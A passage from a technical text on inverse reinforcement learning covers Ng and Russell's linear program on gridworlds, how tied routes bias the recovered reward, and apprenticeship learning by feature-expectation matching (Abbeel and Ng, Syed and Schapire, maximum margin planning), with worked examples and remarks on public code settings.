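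## Running Ng and Russell's method on gridworlds

Ng and Russell tested their algorithms on small problems, including a 5 by 5 gridworld and a continuous version of it. Shaz-5's code repository, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, re-implements these tests and describes how they work.

### The original experiments

In the 5 by 5 grid, the agent starts in the lower left corner and heads for an absorbing goal in the upper right corner. It has four moves, and 30% of the time it goes in a random direction. If the random draw includes the intended direction, the intended move succeeds 77.5% of the time. The algorithm receives the policy and the transition probabilities and has to recover the reward.

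The Gradient reproduces one of Ng and Russell's reward maps, in which only one state has a reward, and notes that a larger $\lambda$ gave a simpler recovered map. As in the corridor, the penalty on nonzero entries suits a true reward this sparse, and a grid with hazards or several goals would be a harder test. Shaz-5 reran the 5 by 5 experiment and reports a close approximation to the true reward, but gives no numerical measure of the difference.

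The 5 by 5 grid also contains exact ties. It is symmetric about the diagonal from start to goal, and reflection across that diagonal swaps up and right. These two moves are therefore equally good in the four diagonal cells before the goal, even with slipping. Without slipping, they would tie in all 16 cells outside the top row and the right column. A deterministic policy must still specify one move in each tied cell, and the linear program treats that move as a preference.

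In the continuous version, the state is a point in the unit square, and each action moves the agent 0.2 in the intended direction, plus noise. The true reward is 1 in the square where both coordinates are at least 0.8, and 0 elsewhere. This square has the same area as one cell of the 5 by 5 grid, but it isn't absorbing. This experiment uses the algorithm for sampled trajectories, with the reward written as a weighted sum of two-dimensional Gaussian features, each a smooth bump that is highest at its centre.

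No finite sum of such bumps can reproduce the sharp edge of the goal square, so the algorithm cannot recover the true reward exactly. It makes more sense to compare how much true reward the learned policy and the expert collect, as Arora and Doshi recommend. The same applies to another of Ng and Russell's test problems, in which a car has to reach the top of a hill. The true reward there is −1 per step until the car arrives, and the algorithm approximates it with 26 Gaussian bumps over the car's position.

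Using sampled trajectories also requires choosing how long they should be and when to stop the loop. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments* (Choi and Kim, 2011) gives the algorithm for trajectories of a fixed length $H$ and features between 0 and 1. Cutting a trajectory off after $H$ steps can lower each feature sum by up to $\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, where the largest possible sum is 10, this error is up to 2.1 for 15 steps and about 0.05 for 50 steps.

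Choi and Kim stop the loop when the expert's estimated value exceeds the newest rival's by at most a small $\varepsilon$, or after a maximum number of rounds. But the newest rival is optimal under the current reward, so the expert's value can't exceed the rival's, apart from sampling errors. To be useful, the test has to check whether the rival's value exceeds the expert's by at most $\varepsilon$.

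### Setting up the linear program

If the expert's complete policy is known, setting up the program for a grid takes only a few steps:

1. Number the cells and build one transition matrix per action. Row $i$ of the matrix for "right" contains the probabilities of ending up in each cell after trying to go right from cell $i$, including the effects of walls and slips.
2. Build the expert's matrix $P_E$ by copying row $i$ from the matrix of the action that the expert takes in cell $i$.
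3. Invert $I - \gamma P_E$.
4. For each cell and each alternative action, subtract the alternative's row from the expert's row and multiply the result by the inverse. This gives the coefficients of one inequality on the reward.
5. Pass the inequalities, the objective and the bound $R_{\max}$ to a solver.

Zhu and colleagues publish about thirty lines of Python that carry out steps 3 to 5. They use CVXPY, a package that lets the user write an optimisation problem almost as it appears on paper and translates it for a solver. They recommend declaring $\lambda$ as a parameter when trying many values of it, so that CVXPY doesn't translate the whole problem again each time.

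Step 2, which is easy to get wrong, does the relabelling that Ng and Russell's formula assumes. Matthew Alger's software library *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) skips this relabelling. For each cell, the library looks up the expert's action there and inverts the matrix for taking that action everywhere, so the values are wrong whenever the expert's route changes direction.

One example is a 2 by 2 grid without slipping, with a reward of 1 in the bottom right cell and $\gamma = 0.9$. The expert starts in the top left cell and goes right, then down to the goal. For the top left cell, the library computes values as if the agent went right forever. The top right cell then has a value of 0, because the agent never goes down to the goal, while the bottom left cell has a value of 9. The gap between going right and going down from the start is therefore −9 instead of 0, and the program rejects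 the true reward as inconsistent with the expert. This kind of error is easy to catch in a gridworld by inserting the true reward into the inequalities and checking that none of the left sides is negative.

### Size and computational cost

In Alger's formulation, the program for an $N$ by $N$ grid has $3N^2$ unknowns, which are each cell's reward, the absolute value of that reward and the cell's smallest gap. With $k$ actions, each cell needs $k-1$ consistency conditions, $k-1$ inequalities to define the smallest gap, two for the absolute value and two for the bound. This gives $2N^2(k+1)$ inequalities in total.

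Each gap generally depends on the rewards of all the cells, so the table of coefficients for the gaps grows much faster than the number of inequalities:

| Grid | Actions | Unknowns | Inequalities | Coefficients for the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 by 5 | 4 | 75 | 250 | 1,875 |
| 16 by 16 | 5 | 768 | 3,072 | 262,144 |
| 100 by 100 | 4 | 30,000 | 100,000 | 300 million |

At 8 bytes per number, the last entry takes up 2.4 gigabytes, and the program uses these coefficients twice. Standard matrix inversion also becomes slow, since doubling the side of the grid multiplies the work by about 64.

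Zhu and colleagues needed only 1.65 seconds for their 16 by 16 grid, even without using any special structure in the matrices. They write that other IRL methods generally take minutes on grids of similar size. This is a general remark, not a timed comparison on the same machine, but the program is clearly fast at this scale.

Larger grids need a formulation without the inverse, like Dong's, which treats the state values as unknowns and the Bellman equations as constraints. This works particularly well in a gridworld because the random part of a slip is the same for every action, so it cancels when we subtract one action's row from another's. The gap is then the chance of not slipping times the difference in value between the two actions' target cells. Each gap therefore involves only two values, and each Bellman equation involves only a cell and its neighbours. The 100 by 100 grid needs 10,000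 more unknowns and 10,000 more equations, but nearly all the coefficients are now zero.

### Settings in public code

The published settings vary. Alger's example uses the 5 by 5 grid with a slip chance of 0.3, $\gamma = 0.2$, $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\lambda = 5$. Another code library, Lu's *irl-imitation* (2017), uses the same slip chance with $\gamma = 0.5$, $R_{\max} = 10$ and $\lambda = 10$.

These values of $\lambda$ aren't safe defaults. At $\gamma = 0.2$, a reward affects the values of only the nearest cells. If the expert moves only up and right until it reaches the goal, a bound on the coefficients shows that the summed margin is always less than 3 times the sum of the absolute rewards. With $\lambda = 5$, the penalty on any nonzero reward therefore exceeds the margin it adds, so the exact solution is zero everywhere. Alger's script fits the recovered map's colour scale to the solver's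 output, so tiny rounding errors around zero could look like a pattern. The numbers on the colour bar are worth checking before interpreting such a map.

### Trajectories with changing goals

Zhu and colleagues also adapt the linear program to an expert whose goal keeps changing. In their example, a "greedy snake" moves around a 48 by 48 grid in which one cell at a time has a reward. When the snake reaches that cell, a new reward appears in a random cell. The snake therefore leaves the same cell in different directions at different times, so no single informative reward explains the whole recording, and the ordinary program is likely to return a reward of zero.

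They therefore split the recording at the moments when the reward moves and solve a separate program for each segment, using only the cells visited in it. If an action could lead to an unvisited cell, they drop that outcome and rescale the probabilities of the others to add up to 1. If every outcome is dropped, they treat the action as a bump into a wall. A segment contains about 42 actions on average, so each program is far smaller than one for all 2,304 cells. The 48 programs took 432 milliseconds in total.

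In every segment, the cell with the highest recovered reward was the true reward's location. The predicted actions matched the snake's 94% of the time. However, the researchers gave the program the times at which the reward moved. Each segment ends when the snake reaches the reward, so picking the last cell of each segment would also have found it. The experiment shows that the adapted program is fast and can handle conflicting goals, but it provides little evidence on whether the program can infer a goal that the expert hasn't reached yet.

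### A 2 by 2 grid with two equal routes

We can see how ties affect the recovered reward by solving the 2 by 2 grid by hand. Let A be the top left cell, B the top right, C the bottom left and G the goal in the bottom right. The true reward is 1 at G and 0 elsewhere, $\gamma = 0.9$, $R_{\max} = 1$, and moves never slip. From A, the routes through B and C are equally good, and the expert happens to go through B. From B and C it goes straight to G, where it stays by pushing against an outer wall.

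Under this policy, the four values are

$$V_G = 10R_G, \quad V_B = R_B + 9R_G, \quad V_C = R_C + 9R_G, \quad V_A = R_A + 0.9R_B + 8.1R_G.$$

The gaps are the differences between the value of the cell that the expert enters and the value of the cell to which an alternative leads:

| Cell | Expert goes to | Gap to staying put | Gap to the other neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | $-R_A + 0.1R_B + 0.9R_G$ | $R_B - R_C$ |
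| B | G | $R_G - R_B$ | $1.9R_G - R_A - 0.9R_B$ |
| C | G | $R_G - R_C$ | $1.9R_G - R_A - 0.9R_B$ |

In G, the agent can push against either of two walls with the same result, so the smallest gap there is always zero. The other two moves from G give the conditions $R_G \ge R_B$ and $R_G \ge R_C$, which are already in the table.

The margin uses the smallest gap in each cell, so it can't exceed the sum of any choice of one gap per cell. Choosing $R_B - R_C$ in A and the gaps to staying put in B and C gives the upper limit

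$$(R_B - R_C) + (R_G - R_B) + (R_G - R_C) = 2(R_G - R_C).$$

The true reward does not involve C, but lowering $R_C$ raises this limit as much as raising $R_G$ does. Lowering $R_C$ widens the gap in value between the expert's choice in A and going down, and between leaving C and staying there. Lowering $R_B$ would widen the gap in B but narrow the gap in A by the same amount.

With $\lambda = 0$, the highest possible margin is 4, and many rewards reach it. For example, we can set $R_A = R_C = -1$ and $R_G = 1$ and give B any reward from −1 to 1. At one extreme B is as bad as C, and at the other it is as good as the goal. With a positive $\lambda$, the program chooses as follows, with the true reward in the last row for comparison:

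| $\lambda$ | Reward of (A, B, C, G) | Smallest gaps in A, B and C | Summed margin | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| between 0 and 1 | (−0.1, 0, −1, 1) | 1, 1, 2 | 4 | $4 - 2.1\lambda$ |
| between 1 and 2 | (0, 0, −0.9, 1) | 0.9, 1, 1.9 | 3.8 | $3.8 - 1.9\lambda$ |
| above 2 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| true reward | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0, 1, 1 | 2 | $2 - \lambda$ |

The change at $\lambda = 1$ comes from the other gaps. Once $R_C$ reaches −0.9, staying in A is as close an alternative to the expert's move as going to C, so lowering $R_C$ further helps only if $R_A$ falls with it. Lowering both by 0.1 adds 0.2 to the margin and $0.2\lambda$ to the penalty, which is worthwhile only when $\lambda$ is below 1.

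When $\lambda$ is between 1 and 2, the objective for the recovered reward is 1.9 times the objective for the true reward, so the program never returns the true reward. The true reward is a solution only at $\lambda = 2$, where its objective is zero and it ties with the zero reward. Following Ng and Russell's advice to choose a $\lambda$ just below the value at which the recovered reward collapses to zero would therefore give C a reward of −0.9, almost as far below zero as the goal's reward is above it.

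If the expert had gone from A to G through C instead, the program would have penalised B by the same amount. Two experts with the same reward would lead to opposite conclusions about B and C because they broke a tie differently.

This error can affect behaviour when the environment changes. Suppose entering B now carries a penalty of 0.5. An agent with the true reward would switch to the route through C, which still has no penalty. An agent with the recovered reward would keep going through B because C is worse under that reward. It would incur the penalty one step from the start, and so lose 0.45 in discounted reward.

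### Reducing the effect of ties

Choi and Kim found it more successful to add up the gaps to all the alternatives, since using only the smallest gap in each state may fail when the expert has several optimal policies. The 2 by 2 grid supports this. Summing every gap, including those in G, gives

$$-4R_A - 3.6R_B - 4R_C + 11.6R_G.$$

The program now returns the true reward for any $\lambda$ between 4 and 11.6. Below 3.6 it returns −1 for A, B and C and 1 for G, which is equivalent to the true reward. It still gives B and C different rewards only between 3.6 and 4. Many alternatives lead away from the goal or delay reaching it, so $R_G$ gets a large coefficient, while the tie contributes only one gap. A drawback of the sum is that adding a redundant action to the model can change the recovered reward. For example, going up and going left from A both leave the agent in place, but the sum counts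 this gap twice.

Komanduru and Honorio's requirement that every gap be at least 1 doesn't help here. No reward can satisfy it because pushing against either wall at G always gives the same result. Even if we merged these two pushes into one action, the gap in A would force C's reward to be at least 1 below B's.

We can also add the tie to the program as a constraint. If recordings show the expert leaving A by both routes, both moves must be optimal, which requires $R_B = R_C$. With this constraint, the original objective returns the true reward for any $\lambda$ between 1 and 2, so Ng and Russell's advice works again. For smaller $\lambda$, it penalises B and C equally. A single deterministic policy can't reveal the tie, because it specifies only one move from A.

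Another option is to forbid negative rewards, as Zhu and colleagues do in their code for choosing $\lambda$. In the 2 by 2 grid, this restriction recovers the true reward for any $\lambda$ between 0 and 2. But if C really were a hazard, the expert's policy would be the same, so the program would leave the hazard out, as in the corridor.

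## Apprenticeship learning by matching feature expectations

The fixes for ties described above are all meant to improve the recovered reward. Abbeel and Ng instead aimed for an apprentice that performs about as well as the expert under the expert's own reward, which stays unknown, and they acknowledge that their algorithm may never recover that reward. The algorithm still infers a reward in every round, but only to find the next policy to try.

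### Why matching is enough

Suppose that the true reward is $R^*(s) = w^{*\top}\phi(s)$, with $k$ known features between 0 and 1 and unknown weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. The return of a policy is then $w^{*\top}\mu(\pi)$, where $\mu(\pi)$ is its vector of feature expectations. If the apprentice finds a policy $\tilde\pi$ whose feature expectations lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the expert's, $\mu_E$, then

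$$\big|w^{*\top}\mu(\tilde\pi) - w^{*\top}\mu_E\big| \;\le\; \|w^*\|_2\, \|\mu(\tilde\pi) - \mu_E\|_2 \;\le\; \varepsilon.$$

The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which says that the inner product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. The second holds because a vector's length is at most the sum of its absolute entries, which is at most 1 here. The bound doesn't depend on the particular weights, so it holds for every reward of this form. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still presents apprenticeship learning as guaranteeing comparable performance when feature expectations match closely, even if the recovered reward is wrong.

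The size of $\varepsilon$ is meaningful only relative to the largest possible return, $1/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ that return is 100, so an $\varepsilon$ of 1 is a loss of 1%.

The expert doesn't have to be optimal for this argument to work. If it performs badly, the apprentice will perform about equally badly. But the features do have to capture what the reward depends on. If the true reward differs from a weighted sum of the features by up to $\eta$ in some states, each policy's return can be off by $\eta/(1-\gamma)$, so the apprentice can fall behind the expert by a further $2\eta/(1-\gamma)$. Abbeel and Ng call this graceful degradation, which is fair when $\eta$ is small. When a serious hazard has no feature, $\eta$ is large and the guarantee is weak.

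### The max-margin algorithm

Abbeel and Ng give two algorithms for finding such a policy. The first proceeds as follows.

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations $\mu^{(0)}$.
2. Find the weights $w$ that put the expert ahead of every policy found so far by the largest possible amount $t$:

$$\max_{t,\,w}\; t \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^\top\mu_E \ge w^\top\mu^{(j)} + t \ \text{ for every } j, \qquad \|w\|_2 \le 1.$$

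3. If $t \le \varepsilon$, stop.
4. Otherwise compute an optimal policy for the reward $w^\top\phi(s)$, add its feature expectations to the list and go back to step 2.

This is close to Ng and Russell's loop for sampled trajectories, but it maximises the expert's smallest lead over any rival instead of a penalised sum of all the leads. It also limits the length of $w$ instead of the size of each weight. That makes step 2 a quadratic program, which a support vector machine solver can solve. A support vector machine is a classifier that separates two sets of points by the plane with the widest gap on either side. Here the expert's feature expectations form one set, the rivals' feature expectations form the other, and $w$ is perpendicular to the plane.

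Limiting the length of the weight vector also makes the reward less arbitrary. In the corridor, where the expert starts in cell 2 and goes right while the first rival goes left, Ng and Russell's loop left the reward of cell 2 undetermined. With the limit, any weight on that cell would use up some of the allowed length without increasing the expert's lead over the rival. The solution is therefore unique, with rewards of about −0.71 for cell 1, 0 for cell 2 and 0.71 for cell 3.

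Ng and Russell's linear program measures its margin between single actions in every state, whereas the margin $t$ compares whole policies from the starting distribution. A state that neither the expert nor any rival policy visits therefore does not affect $t$.

The linear program selects a reward with a wide margin. In the apprenticeship algorithm, the margin $t$ is the distance between the expert's feature expectations and the nearest mixture of the policies found so far, so a wide margin means that the apprentice is still far from matching the expert. When $t$ approaches zero, no reward of the assumed form separates the expert from that mixture.

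At that point the algorithm has a list of policies. For any weights of length at most 1, at least one policy on the list comes within $\varepsilon$ of the expert, but which one depends on the weights. Abbeel and Ng suggest that the designer could inspect the policies and pick an acceptable one. Alternatively, a second quadratic program finds the mixture of policies whose feature expectations are closest to the expert's. An agent follows a mixture by drawing one policy at random at the start and keeping it, so the mixture's feature expectations are the weighted average of its members' feature expectations. A mixture of at most $k+1$ policies is enough, however many rounds the algorithm ran.

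### The projection algorithm

The second algorithm needs no quadratic programming during the search. It keeps one running point $\bar\mu$, the feature expectations of the current mixture, and sets the weights to the difference $w = \mu_E - \bar\mu$. After computing an optimal policy for these weights, with feature expectations $\mu_{\text{new}}$, it moves $\bar\mu$ along the straight line towards $\mu_{\text{new}}$ and stops at the point closest to the expert:

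$$\alpha = \frac{(\mu_{\text{new}} - \bar\mu)^\top(\mu_E - \bar\mu)}{\|\mu_{\text{new}} - \bar\mu\|_2^2}, \qquad \bar\mu \leftarrow \bar\mu + \alpha\,(\mu_{\text{new}} - \bar\mu).$$

$\alpha$ is also the new policy's share in the mixture. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019) add a line that tracks these shares, so the algorithm needs no final search for the best mixture. They also point out that $\alpha$ can fall below 0 or above 1 when $\mu_E$ is only an estimate from recordings, and the program then has to clip it to 0 or 1.

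For a small example, take a commuter who can use two routes, and let the two features be the shares of trips on each. The expert splits its trips evenly, so $\mu_E = (0.5, 0.5)$, and the first policy always takes route 1, so $\bar\mu = (1, 0)$. The weights are

$$w = (0.5, 0.5) - (1, 0) = (-0.5, 0.5).$$

The best policy under these weights always takes route 2, which gives $\mu_{\text{new}} = (0, 1)$. The formula then gives

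$$\alpha = \frac{(-1, 1)\cdot(-0.5, 0.5)}{(-1)^2 + 1^2} = \frac{1}{2}, \qquad \bar\mu = (1,0) + \tfrac12(-1, 1) = (0.5, 0.5).$$

A half-and-half mixture of the two policies matches the expert exactly after one round.

However, if we keep only the weights $(-0.5, 0.5)$ and optimise for them, the commuter always takes route 2. That policy is as far from the expert's feature expectations as the first one was. Other weights wouldn't help, because with unequal weights the best policy always takes the same route, and with equal weights every split is optimal, so nothing favours the even one.

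How much reward this loses depends on why the expert alternated. If alternating was optimal under the true weights, the two weights must be equal, and always taking route 2 earns just as much. If the true weights were $(1, 0)$ and the expert wasn't optimal, the mixture earns 0.5 like the expert, while always taking route 2 earns nothing. The expert may also have alternated for a reason outside the reward, such as a limit on the use of each road, which the weights do not represent.

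The 2 by 2 grid from the previous section shows that the weights from a single round can mean little. Each cell has its own feature, and the expert goes from A through B to the goal G, so its discounted visits to A, B, C and G are $(1, 0.9, 0, 8.1)$. Suppose the first policy takes the equally good route through C, with visits $(1, 0, 0.9, 8.1)$.

| Round | Distance to the expert before the round | Weights on (A, B, C, G) | Best policy under these weights | Its visits |
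|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.27 | (0, 0.9, −0.9, 0) | go to B and stay there | (1, 9, 0, 0) |
| 2 | 1.04 | (0, 0.36, −0.85, 0.49) | go through B to G | (1, 0.9, 0, 8.1) |

The expert and the first policy spend the same time in G, so the goal gets no weight in round 1, and an agent that optimised those weights would never reach it. Optimising the round 2 weights gives the expert's policy, but the penalty on C is larger than the reward for the goal, although the true reward in C is 0. If the first policy had been to stay in A, the round 1 weights would have been $(-9, 0.9, 0, 8.1)$, with no penalty on C, and the search would have ended in that round. The final behaviour is the same in both cases, but the weights depend on the arbitrary choice of first policy.

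### Turning a mixture into one policy

A mixture is an awkward thing to deploy, because the agent's behaviour depends on a coin flip at the start of the run. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, showed how to convert any mixture into a single stochastic policy with the same return. If the mixture gives policy $j$ the share $\lambda_j$, and $m^j$ is that policy's occupancy measure, then

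$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{\sum_j \lambda_j\, m^j(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\sum_j \lambda_j\, m^j(s,a')}.$$

The formula averages visits, which gives a different result from averaging the action probabilities in each state. For example, suppose the agent starts in cell 2 of the corridor and follows an even mixture of "always left" and "always right". Only the "always left" policy ever visits cell 1, so the formula makes the agent go left there every time. Similarly, the agent always goes right in cell 3, and it chooses between left and right with equal probability only in cell 2. Averaging the action probabilities would make it choose with equal probability in cell 1 as well, so it would wander back and forth.

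### How many rounds and demonstrations

Abbeel and Ng prove that both algorithms stop after at most

$$n = O\!\left(\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\right)$$

rounds. The initial distance to the expert is at most $\sqrt{k}/(1-\gamma)$. As long as the distance exceeds $\varepsilon$, every round multiplies it by at most $\sqrt{k/(k + (1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2)}$. This works because the new policy is optimal for weights that point from the mixture towards the expert, so it gets at least as far in that direction as the expert does.

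The expert's feature expectations usually come from recordings. To stay within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's return with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to have

$$m \;\ge\; \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

recorded trajectories. The proof allows half of $\varepsilon$ for errors in the estimate and the other half for imperfect matching. The number of states doesn't appear in either formula, so a finer grid with the same features needs no more demonstrations.

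The numbers are still large. With 64 features and an $\varepsilon$ of 5% of the largest possible return, the proof allows for about 260,000 rounds, and the second formula gives about 400,000 demonstrations at 95% confidence. These are worst cases, and Abbeel and Ng needed far fewer in their experiments.

Zahavy and colleagues explain the projection algorithm's behaviour by identifying the algorithm as a version of the Frank–Wolfe method from 1956. The feature expectations of all deterministic policies and their mixtures form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and the task is to find the point in it closest to the expert. A 5 by 5 grid with four actions has about $10^{15}$ deterministic policies, so nobody could list all the corners. The Frank–Wolfe method only needs the corner furthest in a given direction, which can be found by solving an ordinary planning problem.

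This view removes the logarithm from the bound on rounds and suggests a faster algorithm. In the original, a bad policy from an early round loses weight in the mixture only gradually, as newer policies dilute it. Zahavy and colleagues add "away steps", which directly reduce the weight of the policy that contributes most to the error. The number of rounds then grows with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$. Halving the tolerance therefore adds a fixed number of rounds, whereas under the older bound it would quadruple the total. The fixed number depends on the shape of the polytope and could be large. On a 5 by 5 gridworld, over 100 rounds and 10 runs, the version with away steps had a clear advantage.

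### Abbeel and Ng's experiments

Abbeel and Ng tested their algorithms on gridworlds of 128 by 128 cells with $\gamma = 0.99$ and four moves, each of which had a 30% chance of being replaced by a random move. They divided the grid into 64 square regions of 16 by 16 cells, with one feature per region indicating whether the agent was in it. Each region had a 10% chance of a positive reward, so a typical grid had about six rewarding regions. The agent could start anywhere.

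In the first test, Abbeel and Ng gave the algorithms the expert's exact feature expectations and tracked the distance to the expert over 30 rounds, averaged over 40 runs. The two versions converged at similar speeds, with the simpler projection version slightly ahead.

In the second test, Abbeel and Ng varied the number of recorded trajectories from one to 100,000 and compared the apprentice with three methods of copying the expert. The first repeated the expert's action in any cell the expert had visited in the recordings and moved randomly elsewhere. The other two learned a single rule for each region, either the expert's most frequent action there or a random choice in proportion to the expert's frequencies. The apprentice approached the expert's performance after only a few trajectories, while the first copying method needed far more. The two regional methods never reached that level,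 because a single rule per region is too coarse for navigation. The apprentice needed even fewer trajectories when it was given the locations of the rewarded regions, but not the sizes of the rewards.

The result supports the case for inferring preferences instead of copying actions, but the comparison favoured the apprentice. It could plan with an exact solver for the MDP and was given the regions on which the reward depended. The first copying method couldn't generalise from one cell to its neighbour, so it had to fill in each of the 16,384 cells separately. The apprentice's score was also that of the best policy on its list, as judged by the true reward, which a user wouldn't have.

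The driving experiment had no true reward. One of the researchers drove a simulated car on a three-lane highway for two minutes in each of five styles, from careful driving to hitting as many cars as possible. The features recorded the car's lane, including the verge on either side, and the distance to the nearest car in that lane. After 30 rounds, the researchers inspected the policies and picked one for each style. The learned driving resembled the demonstration in every style. When the goal was to hit other cars, the collision feature was 0.117 for the demonstration and 0.133 for the learned policy.

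Abbeel and Ng remark that the weights generally make intuitive sense, although the theory does not guarantee this. For example, the careful style has negative weights for collisions and for leaving the road. But in the style that stayed in the middle lane and ignored all other cars, the collision weight was slightly positive, at 0.009. The driver was indifferent to collisions but had some anyway, and the learned reward made them mildly desirable. This hardly affects driving on that highway, where the middle lane has a weight of 0.81, but it could matter more on a road where the middle lane offered no advantage.

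### Syed and Schapire's game

An apprentice that matches the expert also matches the expert's mistakes. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, remove this limit for cases where we know the sign of each feature, meaning whether more of it is good or bad. We can then define every feature so that more is better, and the unknown weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. The apprentice looks for the mixture $\psi$ that solves

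$$v^* = \max_\psi \min_w\; \big(w^\top\mu(\psi) - w^\top\mu_E\big).$$

This is a game between the apprentice, who chooses a policy, and an opponent, who chooses the weights that make the apprentice perform worst relative to the expert. The game's value $v^*$ is never negative, because the apprentice could always do what the expert does. When it is positive, the apprentice beats the expert by at least $v^*$ under every permitted reward.

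Suppose the commuter stays at home one day in five for no good reason, so the two routes have shares $(0.4, 0.4)$, and we know that trips on either route are good. Matching these shares exactly would reproduce the wasted days. The solution of the game is $(0.5, 0.5)$, and its value is 0.1 higher than the commuter's whatever the weights are.

Syed and Schapire solve the game with a multiplicative weights algorithm that starts with equal weights on all features. In each round, the algorithm computes the best policy for the current weights, then lowers the weight of each feature, with larger reductions for features on which the policy did better relative to the expert. Features on which the policy did worse therefore count for more in the next round. The final mixture gives equal shares to the policies from all rounds, so computing it needs no quadratic program either.

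Syed and Schapire's bound on the number of rounds grows with $\ln k$, compared with $k \ln k$ for Abbeel and Ng's. At the 5% tolerance used above, going from 64 to 640 features raises Abbeel and Ng's bound about twelvefold and Syed and Schapire's by about 55%. Syed and Schapire also prove that fewer demonstrations suffice, but they believe the same analysis would apply to the projection algorithm, so they don't count this as an advantage of their method.

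The projection and game-based algorithms were compared in a driving simulator with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove fast, was indifferent to collisions and had 1.1 of them per second. The projection algorithm reproduced both its speed and its collision rate, while the game-based apprentice drove equally fast with 0.5 collisions per second. Another expert drove slowly and tried to crash and leave the road. The projection algorithm copied this too, with 2.23 collisions per second, but the game-based apprentice drove at medium speed without any collisions. It drove the same way when it had no expert at all, so its good behaviour in this case came from the signs of the features, not the demonstrations.

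The improvement therefore depends on getting the signs right. If we don't know a feature's sign, Syed and Schapire recommend including both the feature and its negative. Doing this for every feature forces $v^*$ to zero, and the apprentice goes back to imitating the expert.

### Matching in a single linear program

Syed, Bowling and Schapire later replaced the rounds with one linear program. Its unknowns are the apprentice's occupancy measure and a number $B$. The program maximises $B$ while requiring the apprentice's expectation for every feature to exceed the expert's by at least $B$. The flow constraints from the first section ensure that the occupancies belong to a real policy. Abbeel and Ng had mentioned planning over visit rates as a possible direction.

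On gridworlds modelled on Abbeel and Ng's, Syed and colleagues measured the time needed to reach 95% of the expert's return. With 64 regions on a 128 by 128 grid, the linear program took 80 seconds and the fastest version of the multiplicative weights algorithm took 308. On a 48 by 48 grid with a separate feature for each cell, the times were 11 and 1,128 seconds. But the linear program improved less on a bad expert. In a driving test with a fast, careless expert and randomly drawn true weights, the expert's average return was 8.25, the linear program's 8.84 and the multiplicative weights algorithm's 9.83. Both methods have the same guarantee, which covers only the worst case, and nothing in the linear program favours the better policies among those with equal worst-case performance.

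Matching feature expectations leaves a similar choice open. In *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Audiffren, Valko and colleagues (2015) call the problem ill-defined because many policies can have the expert's feature expectations, and they build on maximum entropy methods, which add a rule for choosing among these policies. *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (2024) drops the explicit reward and adjusts the policy directly until its expected features match the expert's. It also learns the features from data. Nothing guarantees that the learned features can express the expert's true reward, so the support for them is experimental.

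## Margins scaled by a loss, and experts who make mistakes

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm learns to match an expert within a single MDP. A robot that crosses unfamiliar terrain needs a rule that carries over to new maps, and *Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) shows how to learn one from example paths. The robots it was intended for already had perception software that described each patch of ground and a planner that found the lowest-cost path. Engineers chose by hand how to turn the descriptions into costs, then adjusted the costs after watching the robot drive. Maximum margin planning learns this mapping from features to costs, using example paths that can come from several maps with different starting points and goals.

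### A margin that grows with the difference

Each example $i$ consists of a map and the expert's path on it. The matrix $F_i$ holds the features of every state-action pair on the map, and the vector $\mu_i$ counts how often the expert's path uses each pair. A path $\mu$ then earns the reward $w^\top F_i\mu$. The method also needs a loss vector $l_i$, which puts a nonnegative number on each state-action pair, so that the total $l_i^\top\mu$ measures how far a path departs from the expert's. A simple choice is to count 1 for every visit to a cell that the expert did not enter. The program is

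$$\begin{aligned} \text{minimise} \quad & \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|_2^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \beta_i\,\zeta_i^{\,q} \\ \text{subject to} \quad & w^\top F_i\mu_i + \zeta_i \;\ge\; w^\top F_i\mu + l_i^\top\mu \quad \text{for every } i \text{ and every path } \mu \text{ on map } i. \end{aligned}$$

The expert's path must beat each alternative path by at least that path's loss. A detour through one new cell must be worse by at least 1, and a route through thirty new cells by at least 30. A fixed margin would be the same for both, but the small detour shares nearly all its features with the expert's path, so only large weights could separate the two by that much. The slack variable $\zeta_i$ is the amount by which example $i$ may fall short of its margin, and this shortfall is penalised. $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty on long weight vectors, $\beta_i$ adjusts for the length of the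 path, and $q$ is 1 or 2.

Scaling the margin does not solve the problem of ties. In the 2 by 2 grid, the expert goes from A to the goal through B, although the route through C is equally good. The path through C visits one cell that the expert did not enter, so the program requires it to be worse by 1. If each cell has its own feature and no reward may exceed zero, the program gives C a reward of −1 and the other cells 0. Ratliff and colleagues got somewhat better results by smoothing the loss so that paths close to the expert's were also acceptable. This smoothing would also shrink the penalty on C.

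### Finding the worst rival with a planner

A map has too many paths to list, but only the rival with the highest $w^\top F_i\mu + l_i^\top\mu$ matters, since an expert that meets the condition for this rival meets it for all of them. Both terms add up step by step along the path, so their sum is the ordinary return under the altered reward $w^\top F_i + l_i^\top$, which adds a bonus wherever the expert did not go. Any planner that can find the best path for a reward can therefore find this rival. This works only for a loss that adds up along the path, which rules out a loss of 1 for every path that differs at all from the expert's.

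At the optimum, each slack variable equals the worst rival's lead over the expert under the altered reward. Substituting that lead for $\zeta_i$ removes the constraints and leaves one function of the weights:

$$c(w) = \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|_2^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \beta_i\Big(\max_\mu\,(w^\top F_i + l_i^\top)\mu - w^\top F_i\mu_i\Big)^q.$$

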